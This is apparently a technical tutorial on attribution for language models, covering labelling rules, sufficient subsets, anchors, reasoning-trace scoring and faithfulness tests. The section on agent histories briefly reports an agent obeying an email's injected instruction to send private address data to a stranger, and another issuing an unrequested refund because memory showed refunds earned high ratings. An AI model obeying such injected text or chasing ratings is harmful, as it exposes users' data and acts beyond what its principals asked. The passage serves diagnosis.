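The axioms behind Shapley values and Integrated Gradients apply only to the scores, and labels can violate all of them. Suppose sentences A, B, C and D have Shapley values of 2, 2, 8 and 0, and an analyst gives the top two a 1 and the others a 0, breaking ties in favour of the earlier sentence. A and C then get a 1. The labels sum to 2 instead of 12, so completeness fails, and A and B get different labels, so symmetry fails. Giving the top four a 1 would include D, which violates the dummy axiom. With a cut-off of 3, linearity fails because a sentence that scores 2 in each of two models gets a 0 in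 both, but it scores 4 in the sum of the models and gets a 1.

### Common rules and what they assume

Marking every sentence with a score above zero works only if irrelevant sentences never get a positive score. Exact Shapley values do not give the irrelevant sentence D a positive score, but LIME's own sampling gave it 0.72, so the rule would mark all four sentences. In a long prompt, sampling error can push about half of the irrelevant sentences above zero.

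Marking the top k features assumes that every input has the same number of important features and that the analyst knows this number. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list values of k from earlier studies. A study of fraud analysis used 6, and another that looked for specific shortcut words used 1 and 2. Krishna and colleagues used 11, a quarter of the average text length. A fixed k can mark one of two features with nearly equal scores and leave out the other, or include a feature that scores far below the rest.

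A fixed minimum score avoids choosing k, but it requires scores from different inputs to be on the same scale. Kamp and colleagues cite a study that counted every token scoring above 0.1, and they object that scores tend to get smaller as sentences get longer. Repetition also lowers Shapley values. Sentence A scores 2 when one other sentence repeats it, but only 0.4 when four others do.

Requiring a minimum share of the total adjusts for scale, but is reliable only when no scores are negative. Suppose the customer adds a fifth sentence, E ("I may have dropped it"), and the scores are 2, 2, 8, 0 and an invented −5. The total falls from 12 to 7, and a quarter of the total falls from 3 to 1.75. A and B now pass the test, although their own scores haven't changed. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, which is 17, avoids this.

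A cutoff based on the change in output is easier to interpret. The analyst marks a sentence if deleting it changes the output by at least a chosen amount, such as ContextCite's factor of 2 in probability. This assumes that the sentences act separately. A and B are redundant, so deleting only one of them doesn't change the output, and neither is marked at any cutoff.

The table shows which sentences four of these rules mark when applied to scores from earlier sections. The last rule adds sentences, highest score first, until their scores add up to at least three quarters of the total.

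| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME, equal weight | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Top 2 | C and one of A, B, D | C and one of A, B | C and one of A, B | C and one of A, B |
| At least a quarter of the total | C | C | C | A, B, C |
| Three quarters of the total together | C | C and one of A, B | C and one of A, B | A, B, C |

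When the model runs on only the marked sentences, it outputs 0 for C alone or C with D, and 12 for C with A or C with B. Marking A, B and C together also gives 12, but either A or B could then be removed without changing the output.

With Integrated Gradients, the quarter rule marks only C for f but marks A, B and C for g, even though the two models give the same output on every real prompt.

### Fitting the number of labels to human annotation

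In many datasets, people have marked words as reasons for a label. Researchers can set k to the average number of marked words, so that each method selects about as many words as people do. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) sets k this way to compare twelve attribution methods with a small network trained to predict annotators' choices from BERT's attention weights. Its k is 3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. The paper's rule drops negative scores, breaks ties in favour of earlier words, and marks the whole text if it has fewer than k words.

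On CoLA, this procedure selects nearly every word. With raw attention weights as the scores, it selected all the words that annotators had marked, but only 21.4% of the words it selected were marked. At that precision, a selection of at most 15 words contains at most about 3.2 marked words on average, so annotators marked about three words or fewer per test sentence, far below the k of 15. That k came from training data that a language model had annotated, though this may not explain the whole gap.

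On CoLA, the twelve methods' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were all between 0.323 and 0.356. Marking every word would give about the same result, so we can learn almost nothing about the methods from these scores. The new network scored 0.468, but it used its own cut-off of 0.5 instead of marking the top 15. On ROC-AUC, which needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than the network on CoLA and HateXplain. So the comparison on CoLA depends heavily on the labelling rule.

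Even a well-chosen k of this kind only makes the labels resemble human ones. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) ran a neural network on only the sentences that annotators had chosen from beer reviews, and these were often not enough to preserve the network's decision. Human annotations are therefore a poor guide to how many sentences a model needs.

### Choosing a length for each input

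Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose k, the number of tokens in the explanation, separately for each text. They rank the tokens by score and mask the top one, then the top two, and so on up to a limit. At each step they measure how much the model's output differs from its output on the full text, and they use the k that gives the largest difference. The limit was 20% of the text for three datasets and 10% for the fourth. For long texts, they tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text, which was about seven times faster.

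The method assumes that the best explanation is the selection of sentences whose removal changes the output most. For the refund request, removing C lowers the output from 12 to 0, and removing more sentences can't lower it further. The shortest selection with the largest change is therefore C alone, but C is not enough for a refund.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also used this criterion to pick the best of several scoring methods for each text. The resulting explanations were significantly more comprehensive than those from any single method on all four datasets, which is unsurprising since the criterion is nearly the same measure as comprehensiveness. They were also significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. This is better evidence because the selection did not use sufficiency.

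Kamp and colleagues use the scores alone to decide how many tokens to mark. Their rule marks a token if its score is above the average for the text and higher than both neighbours' scores. They reason that neighbouring high scores often belong to one phrase, so marking the peak is enough. They tested the rule with DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the important words. It marked 4.5 tokens on average with SHAP's partition explainer and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients, while annotators marked about 4.

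The peak rule increased agreement between Integrated Gradients and other methods compared with a fixed k of 4. But agreement tends to rise when methods mark more tokens, and the rule gave no improvement over a fixed k above 5, so part of the gain may come from marking more tokens. A later paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), uses the same approach and notes that earlier rules of this kind don't explicitly handle negative scores.

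The peak rule is less suitable for sentences. In the refund request, it marks only C, because A and B score below the average of 3. Even if A and B scored higher, neither could be a peak as long as their scores were equal, because they are adjacent.

### What a label leaves out

A yes-or-no label does not keep the sign of a score. With E added to the refund request, the "above zero" rule gives E the same label as D, although E lowers the score and D has no effect on it. Ranking by absolute score would put C and E in the top two, without showing that they push the model in opposite directions.

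A yes-or-no label also discards the size of the score. Under the "above zero" rule, Shapley values of 2 and 8 both become 1. The label also exaggerates small differences near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 3, a sentence that scores 2.99 fails and one that scores 3.01 passes. When the scores come from random samples, the same sentence may pass in one run and fail in the next.

Because A and B are redundant, neither label describes them well. If both get a 1, a reader may conclude that the refund needs both. If both get a 0, a reader may conclude that the reports of damage don't matter. Giving only A a 1 suggests that A matters more than B, when the only difference may be that A comes first.

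Labels can't show joint effects either. Most scoring rules apply to one score at a time, so they don't test whether the marked sentences have a joint effect. A definition that applies to a set of sentences can include that test.

### Necessary sentences and sufficient sets

Some definitions give a yes-or-no answer without scoring each sentence. They start from a decision, made by applying a threshold to the model's output. For example, the shop might pay if the target score is at least 6. A sentence is necessary if deleting it alone reverses the decision. A set of sentences is sufficient if the score is still at least 6 when the model is given only that set.

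In the refund request, only C is necessary. The full prompt is always sufficient when the decision is to pay, so sufficiency is informative only for smaller sets. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its smaller subsets is sufficient. The refund request has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the smallest.

Each sentence's role is now clear. C belongs to both minimal sets, A and B belong to one each, and D belongs to neither.

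The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow quickly. If a decision needs ten facts and the customer states each fact twice in separate sentences, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because each set can use either sentence for each fact. A report that gives only one set should not imply that the other sentences were irrelevant.

An analyst can also look for minimal sets whose removal reverses the decision. In the refund request, these are {C} and {A, B}. Carter and colleagues warn that searching for small sets to remove can produce adversarial artifacts, which are changes that trick the model but reveal little about how it normally decides. When the parts are whole sentences, the analyst can read the edited prompt and judge whether this has happened.

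If adding a sentence can never lower the score, a necessary sentence belongs to every sufficient set. If adding a sentence can lower the score, a sentence that is necessary in the full prompt may not be needed in a shorter one. For example, if the customer wrote "I may have dropped it" and later "The courier has admitted the damage", the second statement might be necessary only to offset the first.

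### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter and colleagues developed a procedure called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) to find minimal sufficient sets without testing every mask. It works as follows:

1. Start with all the features and remove the one whose removal leaves the highest output. Repeat until no features are left.
2. Put the features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold. These features form the first set.
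3. Set them aside and repeat the search on the remaining features, until those are no longer sufficient.

Removing any one of A, B or D from the refund request leaves the output at 12. If the procedure removes the earliest sentence in a tie, it removes A, then D, then B and finally C. Putting C back gives 0, and adding B gives 12, so the first set is {B, C}. The remaining sentences, A and D, give 0, so the search ends. If the procedure removed the latest sentence in a tie, the result would be {A, C}.

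SIS returns only one of the two minimal sets because its sets cannot overlap, and both contain C. Carter and colleagues rule out overlap to keep the search manageable and the number of sets small. SIS does show redundancy when the redundant sentences don't both need the same other sentence. For example, if the shop paid for broken blenders regardless of the date, SIS would return {B} and {A} as separate sets.

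The procedure keeps removing features after the output first falls below the threshold, because the output may rise again. In one image of a handwritten digit, stopping at the first fall would have given a larger set of pixels than necessary. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a returned set loses the decision, though a different, smaller set may also be sufficient. If the baseline input already meets the threshold, SIS returns nothing. This makes sense for a model that approves every refund by default, because no particular sentence is responsible for the approval.

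For twenty sentences, the first search takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of the model. Images have far more features, so *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses gradients to remove many pixels at once. The resulting sets are still guaranteed to be sufficient but may be larger than those from the original procedure.

Carter and colleagues compared SIS with selections of the same length from LIME, Integrated Gradients and single-word masking. For a network that predicted beer reviewers' ratings of aroma, the other methods' selections often failed to reach the threshold. The researchers then lengthened these selections until they reached it, which made them significantly longer than the SIS selections. This comparison favours SIS, because SIS uses the threshold to build its selections.

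A test on DNA is more independent. The researchers trained networks on 422 datasets to predict whether a particular protein would bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already knew the binding patterns, and the SIS selections matched them more closely than the other methods' did.

Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, one way to select features is to add the highest-scoring ones until their total score reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues tested this rule under the name "Top IG" and note that it doesn't guarantee sufficiency. In the refund request, C has a score of 8 on f, which is above the threshold of 6, so the rule stops with C alone. But the model's output for C alone is 0, which is below the threshold.

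### Anchors

SIS treats the features outside the set as missing. Another definition of sufficiency lets those features vary and requires the decision to hold for most of the resulting inputs. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), for example, defines a set as sufficient if the model makes the same decision with probability δ when the set's features keep their values and the rest are drawn from a chosen distribution.

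Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use a similar idea to produce if-then rules. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both, the model will almost certainly classify it as positive. Formally, a set of conditions A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly edited input. This probability is the anchor's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. For text, the conditions are the presence of particular words, so the inputs are binary, as in LIME. But instead of deleting the other words, the method replaces some of them with similar words of the same part of speech.

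The basic search starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest estimated precision. It runs the model more often on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and stops once the runs give strong evidence that the precision is high enough. When several anchors qualify, the method chooses the one with the greatest coverage, the share of edited inputs to which it applies.

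For the refund request, let the edited inputs keep each unfixed sentence with probability ½:

| Sentences held fixed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.125 |

The search adds C first and then A or B. Coverage rules out the set of all three sentences but doesn't distinguish between the two pairs.

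The result also depends on how often the edited inputs keep the other sentences. If each is kept with probability 0.8 instead of ½, A and B are both missing only 4% of the time. C alone then has a precision of 0.96 and counts as an anchor, even though a prompt containing only C gets no refund. The label is correct in the sense that C is enough when the rest of the letter is mostly intact, but a reader could easily take it to mean that C is enough on its own.

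In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations. Part of the reason may be that a rule, unlike a list of weights, makes clear when it applies. The advantage is smaller when the features are whole sentences, since another customer is unlikely to write "The blender arrived broken" word for word.

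Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, discuss an earlier method that searches for a short set of words that makes a language model likely to produce a given word. They object that its yes-or-no labels make it hard to judge whether it is more faithful than other methods. That is true for tests that need a full ranking, but researchers can still compare selections of the same length by running the model on the selected words alone, or on the text without them.

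### When a label is the right output

Labels are appropriate when someone has to act on each sentence. For example, an editor shortening a prompt must keep or delete each sentence. Similarly, an investigator has to decide which documents to remove after an attack. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ContextCite's scores to select the most relevant parts of a long context, then have the model answer again from those parts alone, which improved question answering on multiple benchmarks.

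In such cases, the analyst can choose the cut-off by comparing results. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model write descriptions from example texts in which high-scoring tokens are highlighted. The paper compares two highlighting rules, each with five values of k from 1 to 16, and keeps the combination that gave the best descriptions. This is a sound way to choose a rule for that task, but it doesn't identify a general boundary between important and unimportant tokens.

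A yes-or-no label is useful for a narrow question, such as whether a lender's decision would have changed without a sentence about the applicant's neighbourhood. Deleting the sentence and checking whether the decision changes answers this directly. Scores are better for dividing credit among sentences, comparing how strongly they affect the output, or combining results across prompts.

### How to report a label

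An analyst who reports labels can make them checkable by following a few steps:

1. Choose the decision threshold and the labelling rule before looking at the scores.
2. State the scoring method, the target score, the baseline, and how the rule treats ties and negative scores.
3. Run the model on the selected sentences alone and on the prompt without them.
4. Vary the cut-off and report where the selection changes. If the scores come from random samples, repeat the calculation and report how often each sentence passes.
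5. Drop each selected sentence in turn, then try replacing it with sentences outside the selection, to look for unnecessary members and substitutes.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) provides a useful template for the fourth step. It keeps a growing share of the highest-scoring words, from none to all in increments of a tenth, and measures how similar each new response is to the original. For twenty ranked sentences, running the model on the top k and on the rest, for every k, takes only 40 runs.

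The quarter rule gave different results for the refund request because its 25% cut-off falls between the shares that A and B receive under the two methods. With Shapley values, A and B each receive 16.7% of the total and C receives 66.7%. With Integrated Gradients on g, A and B each receive 26.7% and C receives 46.7%. The rule therefore marks C under both methods, but marks A and B only under Integrated Gradients. With a cut-off of 15%, both methods mark A, B and C, and at 30% both mark only C.

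A complete report on the refund request could read: "We calculated exact Shapley values by deleting sentences and marked those with at least a quarter of the total, which selected only C. The output is 0 with C alone and 0 without it, so C is necessary but not sufficient. Adding either A or B to C restores the full score of 12. A cut-off of one sixth or less would also have selected A and B."

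## Sentences in a model's own reasoning

A reasoning model writes a text of its own, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. For the refund request, the trace might read:

1. The shop pays if the item was broken and the claim is in time.
2. The customer says the blender arrived broken.
3. The claim came within 30 days.
4. So both conditions are met.

An analyst can delete each of these sentences in turn and rerun the model, as with the customer's letter. If sentence 4 alone is enough for the model to answer "pay", deleting any of the first three changes nothing, and leave-one-out gives all the credit to sentence 4. But the model would probably not have written sentence 4 without sentences 2 and 3, and leave-one-out misses this because it only measures how the answer depends on the finished trace.

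### What absence means in a trace

Masking assumes that the analyst can keep or remove each sentence independently. That is reasonable for the customer's letter, because removing one sentence leaves the others as they were. In the trace, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps a conclusion without its premises, which is a text the model would be unlikely to write. LIME and Shapley values average over many such masks.

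The baseline is also harder to define, because a sentence can be absent from a trace in several ways.

| What the analyst does | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Deletes the sentence and keeps the rest | Its effect on how the model reads the finished trace |
| Stops the trace before and after the sentence and forces an answer each time | Its effect on what the model would answer at once |
| Lets the model write a new continuation from that point | Its effect on the later reasoning and the answer |
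| Repeats this until the content stays out | The effect of the content, wherever it might appear |

The last option deals with restatement. If the analyst cuts sentence 2 and lets the model continue, the next sentence may still include the broken blender. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) counts how many rounds of resampling it takes to eliminate a sentence's content, calls this number the sentence's resilience, and measures the effect on the answer once the content is absent. In decision-making tasks, edits that the model had not written itself had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, which is a reason to distrust low scores obtained by editing a trace.

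Integrated Gradients has the same problem. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies it to traces, usually with the padding token as the baseline, and combines the token scores by segment. The paper describes the method as capturing indirect influence, which it does inside the network, where the activations for sentence 4 depend on sentence 2. But the wording of the trace stays fixed along the path from the baseline to the input, so the scores omit the effect of sentence 2 on whether the model writes sentence 4.

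### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring a sentence in a reasoning trace. One forces an answer by stopping the model and appending "Therefore, the final answer is", 100 times at each sentence. A sentence's score is the difference between the forced answers just before and just after it. This method can miss the importance of an early sentence that sets the model on the right course, because forced answers stay wrong until the model performs a necessary calculation, which it may always do late in the trace.

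Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. The researchers generated 100 continuations with sentence Sᵢ in place and 100 in which the model wrote some other sentence Tᵢ at that position. The counterfactual importance of Sᵢ is

D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the final answer with Sᵢ, A′ is the final answer without it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

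The condition on Tᵢ matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations with a given sentence end in "pay". Without it, 80 of 100 continuations begin with an equivalent sentence, and 72 of those end in "pay". The other 20 begin differently, and only 6 of them end in "pay".

| Continuations compared with the original | Share ending in "pay" | Importance |
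|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 78% | 0.06 |
| The 20 that begin differently | 30% | 1.03 |

If equivalent sentences lead to the same answers, as they do here, the unfiltered measure can only underestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. Bogdan and colleagues write instead that the measure may overestimate it.

Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements automatically count as different. It is convenient but has no special connection to meaning. The estimate is also noisy when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter.

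The main model was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. From 1,000 problems in the MATH dataset, the researchers chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so resampling at every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per trace. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types.

With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, the highest scores went to sentences that state a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack, such as those beginning "Wait". Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they make up more than half of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

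In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this increase, because it had planned the conversion but not yet carried it out.

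The choice of problems probably contributes to the result. On a problem the model always solves, resampling hardly changes the answers and every sentence scores about 0. On problems it solves about half the time, choosing a different plan is an obvious way to change the outcome.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. Like deletion, this keeps the wording of the trace fixed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers call these correlations substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of effect measured. Even so, the two methods could often rank sentences differently. The researchers didn't run LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients on the traces.

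Counterfactual importance has no sign, so a sentence that pushes the model toward a wrong answer can score as high as one that steers it back to the right one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a signed measure called the advantage, which is the change in expected reward that a step produces. In one version, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct, so the advantage measures how much a step helped the model to be right. In another, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the original trace's answer, so the advantage measures how much a step led the model to the answer it gave.

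Advantages satisfy a form of completeness. Each one is the expected reward after a step minus the expected reward before it, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. If the model solves a problem half the time, the advantages along a correct trace add up to 0.5. But a step the model would almost always write gets an advantage near 0, however necessary it is. In the example above, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, while the expected reward after the step is 0.60 higher than for continuations that begin differently.

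### Labelling steps as removable

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, give steps a yes-or-no label instead of a score. They look for a short selection of steps that still leads to the correct answer, and require two things of it:

- Sufficiency: when the model sees only these steps and has to answer, at least four of five attempts are correct.
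- Attainability: the model finds the selection reasonably predictable. A value of 1 means as predictable as the full trace, and 0 means as surprising as stating the answer straight after the problem. The selection needs at least 0.8.

Attainability partly corrects deletion's tendency to produce text the model wouldn't write. The researchers also removed steps that give away the answer on their own, such as "So the answer is −21", and cut each trace at the earliest point where it was sufficient. They kept only problems that the model solved with reasoning and usually failed without it, which left between 114 and 235 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, depending on the model.

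The procedure selects steps in two stages. First, it uses gradients to find steps with little direct or indirect influence on the last step, and drops them together. Then it tries dropping the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. It labels steps dropped in the first stage "removable" and steps that survive both stages "important", and leaves steps dropped in the second stage unlabeled.

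The table gives the average size of the final selection for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, as a percentage of the shortened trace. Smaller is better.

| How the procedure ranks steps | Selection size |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 26.1% |
| Gradient | 27.8% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% |
| Random order | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the trace | 41.6% |

Integrated Gradients does best, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation and used plain gradients. Random order comes surprisingly close, which suggests that testing each removal matters more than the ranking. Across five models and two datasets, plain gradients did better than random order in nine of ten cases, usually by 2 to 4 points, and Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten.

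Nikankin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the labels from the model's activations at each step. It was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. The activations at a step depend only on the text up to that step, so they contain this information before the model writes the steps that use it. The probe did nearly as well on labels from the random-order search, so it wasn't just recovering the gradient ranking.

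Gemini, given the problem and the whole trace, got at most 60%. The researchers conclude that text alone is probably not enough. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from labelled steps while Gemini had only a written definition, based on whether later sentences keep their logical support. ModernBERT, a text model trained on the labels, did better than Gemini but worse than the probe. The activations are computed from the text, so the result concerns how easy the information is to extract.

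The 80% also applies only to the clearest cases. The researchers say that importance is continuous and that they labelled only the two extremes. By their averages, 40% to 53% of the steps in the shortened traces have no label.

Redundant sentences make missing labels harder to interpret. Applied to the refund letter, the second stage would label only one of A and B important and leave the other unlabeled. The analysis also leaves out errors that led to a wrong answer, because it covers only traces that reached the correct one.

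### Carrying influence through the trace

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score the sentences of the prompt but use the reasoning to do it. The usual approach scores each prompt sentence by its direct influence on the output and ignores its influence through intermediate sentences. Their method, CAGE, works as follows:

1. Use any attribution method to score how much every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the trace, influenced each generated sentence.
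2. Set negative scores to 0 and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1.
3. Multiply the influences along every path from the prompt to the output and add up the paths.

If the matrix A holds the direct influences, the total influences are

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward.

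Suppose trace sentence 2 draws equally on A and B in the customer's letter, and trace sentence 3 draws only on C. Sentence 4 takes 0.4 of its influence from sentence 2, 0.4 from sentence 3 and 0.2 directly from C.

| Influence on trace sentence 4 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Through the graph | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Their coverage measure is the share of relevant prompt sentences whose score lies within 50% of an equal split.

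| Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated Gradients, graph | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing one sentence, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing one sentence, graph | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

The graph improves single-sentence replacement a lot and Integrated Gradients only a little. The measure may favour the graph, since tracing several paths tends to spread scores more evenly, and even scores do well on this measure. In a second test, the researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. The graph improved the result in all 120 comparisons, by average margins of 11% to 16%. The researchers did not include surrogate methods such as ContextCite in the comparison.

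Rescaling makes the prompt scores for each output sentence sum to 1, even for a filler sentence such as "Let me think", so the total can't reveal an error. Dropping negative scores hides sentences that counted against the output. But without these two steps, the influences can grow or change sign along the paths. On Qwen 3 14B, single-sentence replacement lost its advantage on one of the two removal measures without the rescaling.

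### Necessity and sufficiency in an agent's history

An agent is a language model that uses tools and memory over several steps, so its history mixes its own writing with text from outside. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a customer-service agent that issues a refund to a user who only asked about a late parcel. Because nothing failed, a search for errors would not explain the refund. Their method traces it to a memory recording that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

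The method first reveals the history piece by piece and records how much each piece raises the log-probability of the final action. It uses only one order, so for the customer's letter it would give A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0, 12 and 0, as the order A, B, C, D did in the Shapley calculation. It also shares the weakness of forced answers, because it measures the probability that the model takes the action immediately.

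Within the highest-scoring pieces, the method scores each sentence s by adding two quantities:

Drop = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

Hold = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context)

Drop measures necessity and Hold measures sufficiency. The full-context term cancels, so the score is the log-probability with s alone minus the log-probability with everything except s. In the refund letter, C gets 0 − 0 = 0, while A, B and D each get 0 − 12 = −12. The method finds C but gives A the same score as the irrelevant D, because A has no effect without C. If the shop paid for broken blenders regardless of the date, A and B would each get 12 − 12 = 0, and C and D would each get −12. So the method can detect substitutes when each is sufficient alone.

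Qian and colleagues built eight agent histories with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, an email contained instructions to send private address data to a stranger, and the agent obeyed. The method ranked the email highest among the pieces of that history and the injected instruction highest within the email. To compare methods, the researchers checked how often the top one, three or five sentences included a sentence that all five human annotators had marked.

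| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

The comparison uses ContextCite in place of LIME. A gradient method ran out of memory on the longer histories. SHAP isn't included in the comparison or in the experiments in *Thought Anchors*, the removable-step paper or the attribution-graph paper. Bogdan and colleagues do, however, cite a 2023 post by Leo Gao on Shapley values for chains of thought.

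Drop plus Hold leads only narrowly. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the gap in the first column may be only two cases out of sixteen. The annotators judged which sentences had probably contributed to the action, so the test measures plausibility.

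## Testing whether the scores fit the model

Agreement with human annotators shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to what the model does. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If annotators had outlined the animal in each photograph, an explanation that highlighted the snow would have scored badly, even though it was correct. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that faithfulness comes first, because a faithful explanation can help diagnose a model even if it is implausible.

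In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had three language models judge whether one sentence implies another. They then measured the correlation between each explanation's overlap with the words annotators had marked and its result on a faithfulness test. The six correlations were between −0.018 and 0.033. Noise in either measure would also pull a correlation towards zero, so this doesn't prove that overlap and faithfulness are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

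### Deletion, insertion and two measures from ERASER

Most faithfulness tests edit the input according to the scores and record the output. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise early. The tester then summarizes each curve as one number, either the area under it or the average of its points.

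For the refund request, Shapley values rank C first, then A and B, then D. Leave-one-out also ranks C first but ties the other three sentences, so its scores also fit the order C, D, A, B.

| Curve | Order | Output at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | C, A, B, D | 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4 |
| Deletion | C, D, A, B | 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4 |
| Insertion | C, A, B, D | 0, 0, 12, 12, 12 | 7.2 |
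| Insertion | C, D, A, B | 0, 0, 0, 12, 12 | 4.8 |

Insertion can separate the two orders because C has no effect without A or B. During deletion, the output is already 0 once C is removed, so the rest of the order makes no difference.

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, popularised two measures for a selected set of features r:

comprehensiveness = v(full input) − v(input without r),

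sufficiency = v(full input) − v(r alone).

Higher is better for comprehensiveness, and lower is better for sufficiency, despite the name.

| Selected set | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| A and C | 12 − 12 = 0 | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| D | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 |

The set {C} has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, while {A, C} is perfect on both. A tester who reported only comprehensiveness couldn't tell the two sets apart, and one who reported only sufficiency would rate C no higher than D.

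### The objection that reduced inputs are unnatural

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests partly because an unnatural input may itself lower the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this common objection incomplete because, for one trained model, the change in words undoubtedly caused the change in output.

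Their own argument is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But a model learns nothing about kinds of input that never occur in training, so its response to them depends largely on its random starting weights and its training settings. Suppose a classifier learned the sentiment of single words, and an analyst scores each word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every score then involves the model's output for a lone mask token, and that output depends largely on the starting weights and training settings.

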